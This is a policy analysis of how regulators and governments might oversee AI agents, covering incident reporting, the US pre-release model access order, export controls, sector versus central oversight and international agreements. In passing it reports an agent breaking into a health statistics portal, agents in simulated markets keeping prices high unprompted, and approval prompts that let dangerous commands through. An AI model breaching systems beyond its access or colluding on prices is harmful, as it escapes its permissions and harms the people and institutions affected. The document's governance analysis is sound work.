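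All four regulators agreed that existing law applies to agents and that an agent's autonomy doesn't relieve an organisation of its duties. This is a useful answer to a vendor who claims that agents fall outside the rules, but it doesn't divide responsibility between the vendor, the model developer and the shop, which respondents had asked about. The paper states that it isn't policy. The joint work the regulators plan for 2026–27 is research on subjects such as user interfaces, consumer robots and people's attitudes to AI.

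Only the individual members can produce binding results. The ICO is developing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which could resolve the data protection side of the conflict over logs but couldn't bind the FCA. The ICO also invites developers of agents that serve the public interest to use its sandbox, where it advises them as they work on a product.

The forum also lacks some of the relevant regulators. If a British hospital used the same agent, the forum's members would cover data protection, payments, competition and some cyber security rules. The regulators for medical products, procurement and employment are not members, so nobody at the forum would be responsible for the suture either.

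### Incident reports and public contracts

In the earlier example, wrong substitutes injured about 24 patients a year across 1,000 hospitals, too few for any one hospital to see a pattern. If all 1,000 reported to one body, it would receive two reports a month and could notice within a few months that the same catalogue error kept recurring. If half reported to a medical device regulator and the rest to a health inspectorate or nobody, the pattern could take years to find.

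Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked systems for sharing incident data and other security information second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The sample was small, but the arithmetic above is an independent reason to agree with them.

A reporting duty would shorten only the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it. After an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian health statistics portal, the company took 54 days to discover the breach and another month to tell the government. A 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have removed most of that month but none of the 54 days.

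After that summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI called voluntary reports from AI companies insufficient. Arnold wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more insight into how companies use agents internally. The investigative powers are essential. California says OpenAI publicly disclosed only about a third of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators. If so, a channel that relied on public disclosures would have missed the rest.

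Governments have begun to build channels for reporting problems related to those AI agents cause. A US executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but a software flaw is different from an agent misusing its access. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, including those on data protection and cyber security. A hospital could then report the theft of its agent's credentials once, and the system would pass the report to both the data protection and cyber security authorities. The body running such a channel would hold a detailed list of other organisations' weaknesses, so it would need very good security.

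Public contracts can work sooner than new laws. One hospital may be too small to persuade a vendor to save the agent's notes or give notice before changing the model. If 200 hospitals used the same clause, the vendor would find it easier to agree. But any mistake in the clause would then appear in all 200 contracts, so a few hospitals should try the wording before it becomes standard.

### US access to models before release

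In summer 2026 the US government coordinated security, trade and technology policy quickly and with little public explanation. It was responding to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had strong hacking abilities. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to design a voluntary framework with developers. A classified test measures a model's hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order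 does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several gaps in the order. It didn't define the models it covered, provided no new money, and left the resources and roles for technical work such as testing unclear. Developers could also decline to take part. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, yet the order gave NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, only a consulting role.

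Commerce nevertheless took the most forceful step. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives the sequence:

- On 12 June, Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them.
- On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to.
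- On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.
- In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but didn't publish it.

Adam Conner, who wrote that article for the left-leaning think tank, concludes that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step creates one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions.

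The description is fair about incentives, because a company that has watched the government withdraw a competitor's model will think hard before refusing a request. It is less accurate about the law, because OpenAI didn't need a permit and might have won in court if it had refused. According to a legal analysis at Just Security, a law and policy site, a mandatory permit system would need authority from Congress or an existing statute, and courts would otherwise quickly block it. But export controls have their own legal basis, so the government could exert much of the same pressure without a permit system.

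In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covered and who had access to its text. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still withholding details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Secrecy is easier to justify for the hacking test itself, since its contents could help attackers. The government could publish the approval criteria, the deadlines and the right to appeal without revealing any hacking techniques.

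Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, according to Conner. If the hospital's agent had run on Fable, staff would have had to do its work by hand for 19 days, with no warning. In that time the agent takes about 1,270 actions, of which 190 place, change or pay for an order. The Brennan Center (2026), a US law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using the model, so a European hospital would have lost its agent whichever account of the measure is right. The government's order offers rural hospitals help with cyber security, but it has no procedure for hospitals that already depend on a model the government withdraws.

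A health ministry could have asked for a few days' notice or a temporary exception for essential services. Commerce might have been right to refuse if the danger was urgent, but its decision would have been better informed, because somebody would have compared the risk of leaving the model available with the risk of switching it off. Conner accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, and wants Congress to make that power subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto.

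### Central direction or sector expertise

Some facts about a model are the same in every sector. A model's ability to break into a computer network doesn't depend on whether it buys supplies or handles loan applications, so one skilled team can test it for every sector. Few regulators could afford such a team, and a small regulator that tried to do its own testing might do it badly. If a central body also sets shared definitions, a vendor can prepare one set of evidence for all its customers.

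A central body could also detect harm that crosses sectors. DRCF describes simulated markets in which agents kept prices above competitive levels without being told to. These were controlled experiments, so nobody knows yet how common such behaviour will be in real trade. If suppliers' pricing agents did this to hospitals, a health regulator would see only that gloves were expensive, and a competition regulator might never look at the hospitals' purchasing agents. Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which draws on a 2026 workshop with Brookings, argues that existing frameworks aren't equipped for the system-level risks that arise when many agents interact.

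Voluntary coordination is weak because a developer with something to hide can stay out. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the June order created a basis for workable regulation but failed to make it mandatory. Mandatory rules would also have to be public, which would address much of Conner's criticism.

Sector regulators know things that a central body would take years to learn. A medical device regulator knows that two sutures of the same thickness can dissolve at different rates, and a bank supervisor knows how quickly a transfer becomes irreversible. Most of the purchasing agent's danger comes from such details, which a test of the underlying model would not reveal. A model that is safe enough to draft tenders might still be too risky to choose surgical supplies.

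Several centres can also protect against one another's mistakes. A Brookings article on global AI policy compares distributed governance to a computer network, which keeps working when one part fails. The withdrawal of Fable supports the analogy, since a single department's decision took the model away from everyone. But redundancy helps only if the centres' work overlaps. In the suture example, none of the seven authorities checks the comparison, and adding an eighth with equally narrow duties would still leave it unchecked.

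The free-market think tank AEI opposes central vetting for a different reason. It argues that standards shaped by practitioners adapt better to new technology, and that licensing may protect established companies from competitors. The competition concern is serious, because a large developer can wait 30 days for a government review more easily than a start-up can. But AEI's argument supports industry standards more than sector regulators, and practitioners also make mistakes. For example, companies chose the approval prompts that let most dangerous commands through in Anthropic's experiment.

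The two cases conflict less if governments assign each decision to whoever has the relevant facts. A central body could test models for dangerous abilities, maintain the vocabulary and run the incident channel. Sector regulators could decide which actions an agent may take in their field and how many errors are acceptable. The hospital would consult the central body about the model and its sector regulator about sutures.

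Somebody must also resolve conflicts, and neither a forum nor a set of independent sector regulators reliably does so. When two regulators disagree about logs, a lead body could give them six months to agree and, if they don't, publish a provisional answer that they could later replace. This wouldn't require transferring powers, but the law would have to protect organisations that relied on the provisional answer in good faith and prevent that answer from weakening any right that patients already have.

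### Coordination between countries

Countries face the same coordination problem as regulators within a single country, but have no government above them to set a deadline. A purchasing agent in one country may run on a model from a second and send data to a server in a third. Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* warns that agents can amplify cross-border threats, including disruption of critical infrastructure.

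Technical standards are the least controversial starting point. If suppliers in ten countries recognise the same form of agent identity, the hospital's ordering system can check them all the same way. But governments compete to write the standards. Through its initiative, NIST seeks US leadership in standards bodies and aims at "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Other countries may still adopt a good American standard, as many organisations abroad did with NIST's AI framework, but they may hesitate if they suspect it favours American vendors.

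Governments can also test agents together. In 2025, public AI institutes from several countries, including Singapore, Japan and the UK, ran a joint exercise that covered information leaks, fraud and hacking. Such work depends on access to models, and Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, European authorities might have to evaluate an American model after its release, when hospitals may already be using it.

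At the OECD, officials from several countries are comparing their experience with agents in public services. In *Governing with agentic AI*, they explain that a shared challenge brought them together "more than any formal mandate", and that they don't expect agents to develop identically in each country. This informality makes candid discussion easier, but the group can't require anything of its members' governments. The OECD also runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, in which developers of advanced AI describe how they reduce risks, so that outsiders can compare them. Participation is voluntary, and because the framework is for developers, it wouldn't show whether a hospital had limited what its agent could spend.

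Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could be valuable to governments in Australia's position. But the text sets no common limits on risk and no deadlines, so a signatory that sent an alert after a month could argue that it had kept its promise.

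Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A UN framework could include the countries missing from Paris, but it would need their agreement, and the easiest way to get that in a year is to make the text vague. A narrower agreement on when and how to report incidents would probably achieve more, since countries could accept it without deciding together how much risk to tolerate.

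A post at Just Security argues that governance of agents should build on existing international law that isn't specific to AI, which avoids waiting for a treaty. But international law mostly binds states, and a private company's agent that enters a foreign database isn't automatically acting for the company's home government. The injured country may have to rely on its own criminal law or on the company's willingness to cooperate.

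Brookings has also published proposals specifically for agents in Signé and Yee Amezaga's *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, which discusses how agents strain existing governance and what practical oversight should look like. A Chinese commentary on the article, 虎嗅网's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), reports that it shifts attention from what a model says to what the system did, why it had permission and who is responsible. It recommends checks at several points while an agent runs, with monitoring, logs, escalation to people, audits and redress. It also stresses the people who are affected by an agent but neither built it nor use it.

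Countries with very different laws could ask for this information in the same form. In the suture case, the hospital would report that the agent ordered a substitute, a clerk approved it under the purchasing manager's rule, and the manager must explain it to the patient. A regulator in another country could understand this report even if that country had different liability laws. If affected groups joined the discussion of what to report, a patient or surgeon might ask about sutures sooner than a software vendor would.

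The commentary adds that an agent running on a local model can still act abroad, because any tool it uses may contact a foreign server. It suggests writing jurisdiction into the agent's permissions. The hospital could do this without waiting for a treaty, by listing the countries to which its agent may send data and having the network block transfers to any others. The list wouldn't determine which country's regulator should investigate if a permitted server in Canada leaked a French hospital's operating schedule.
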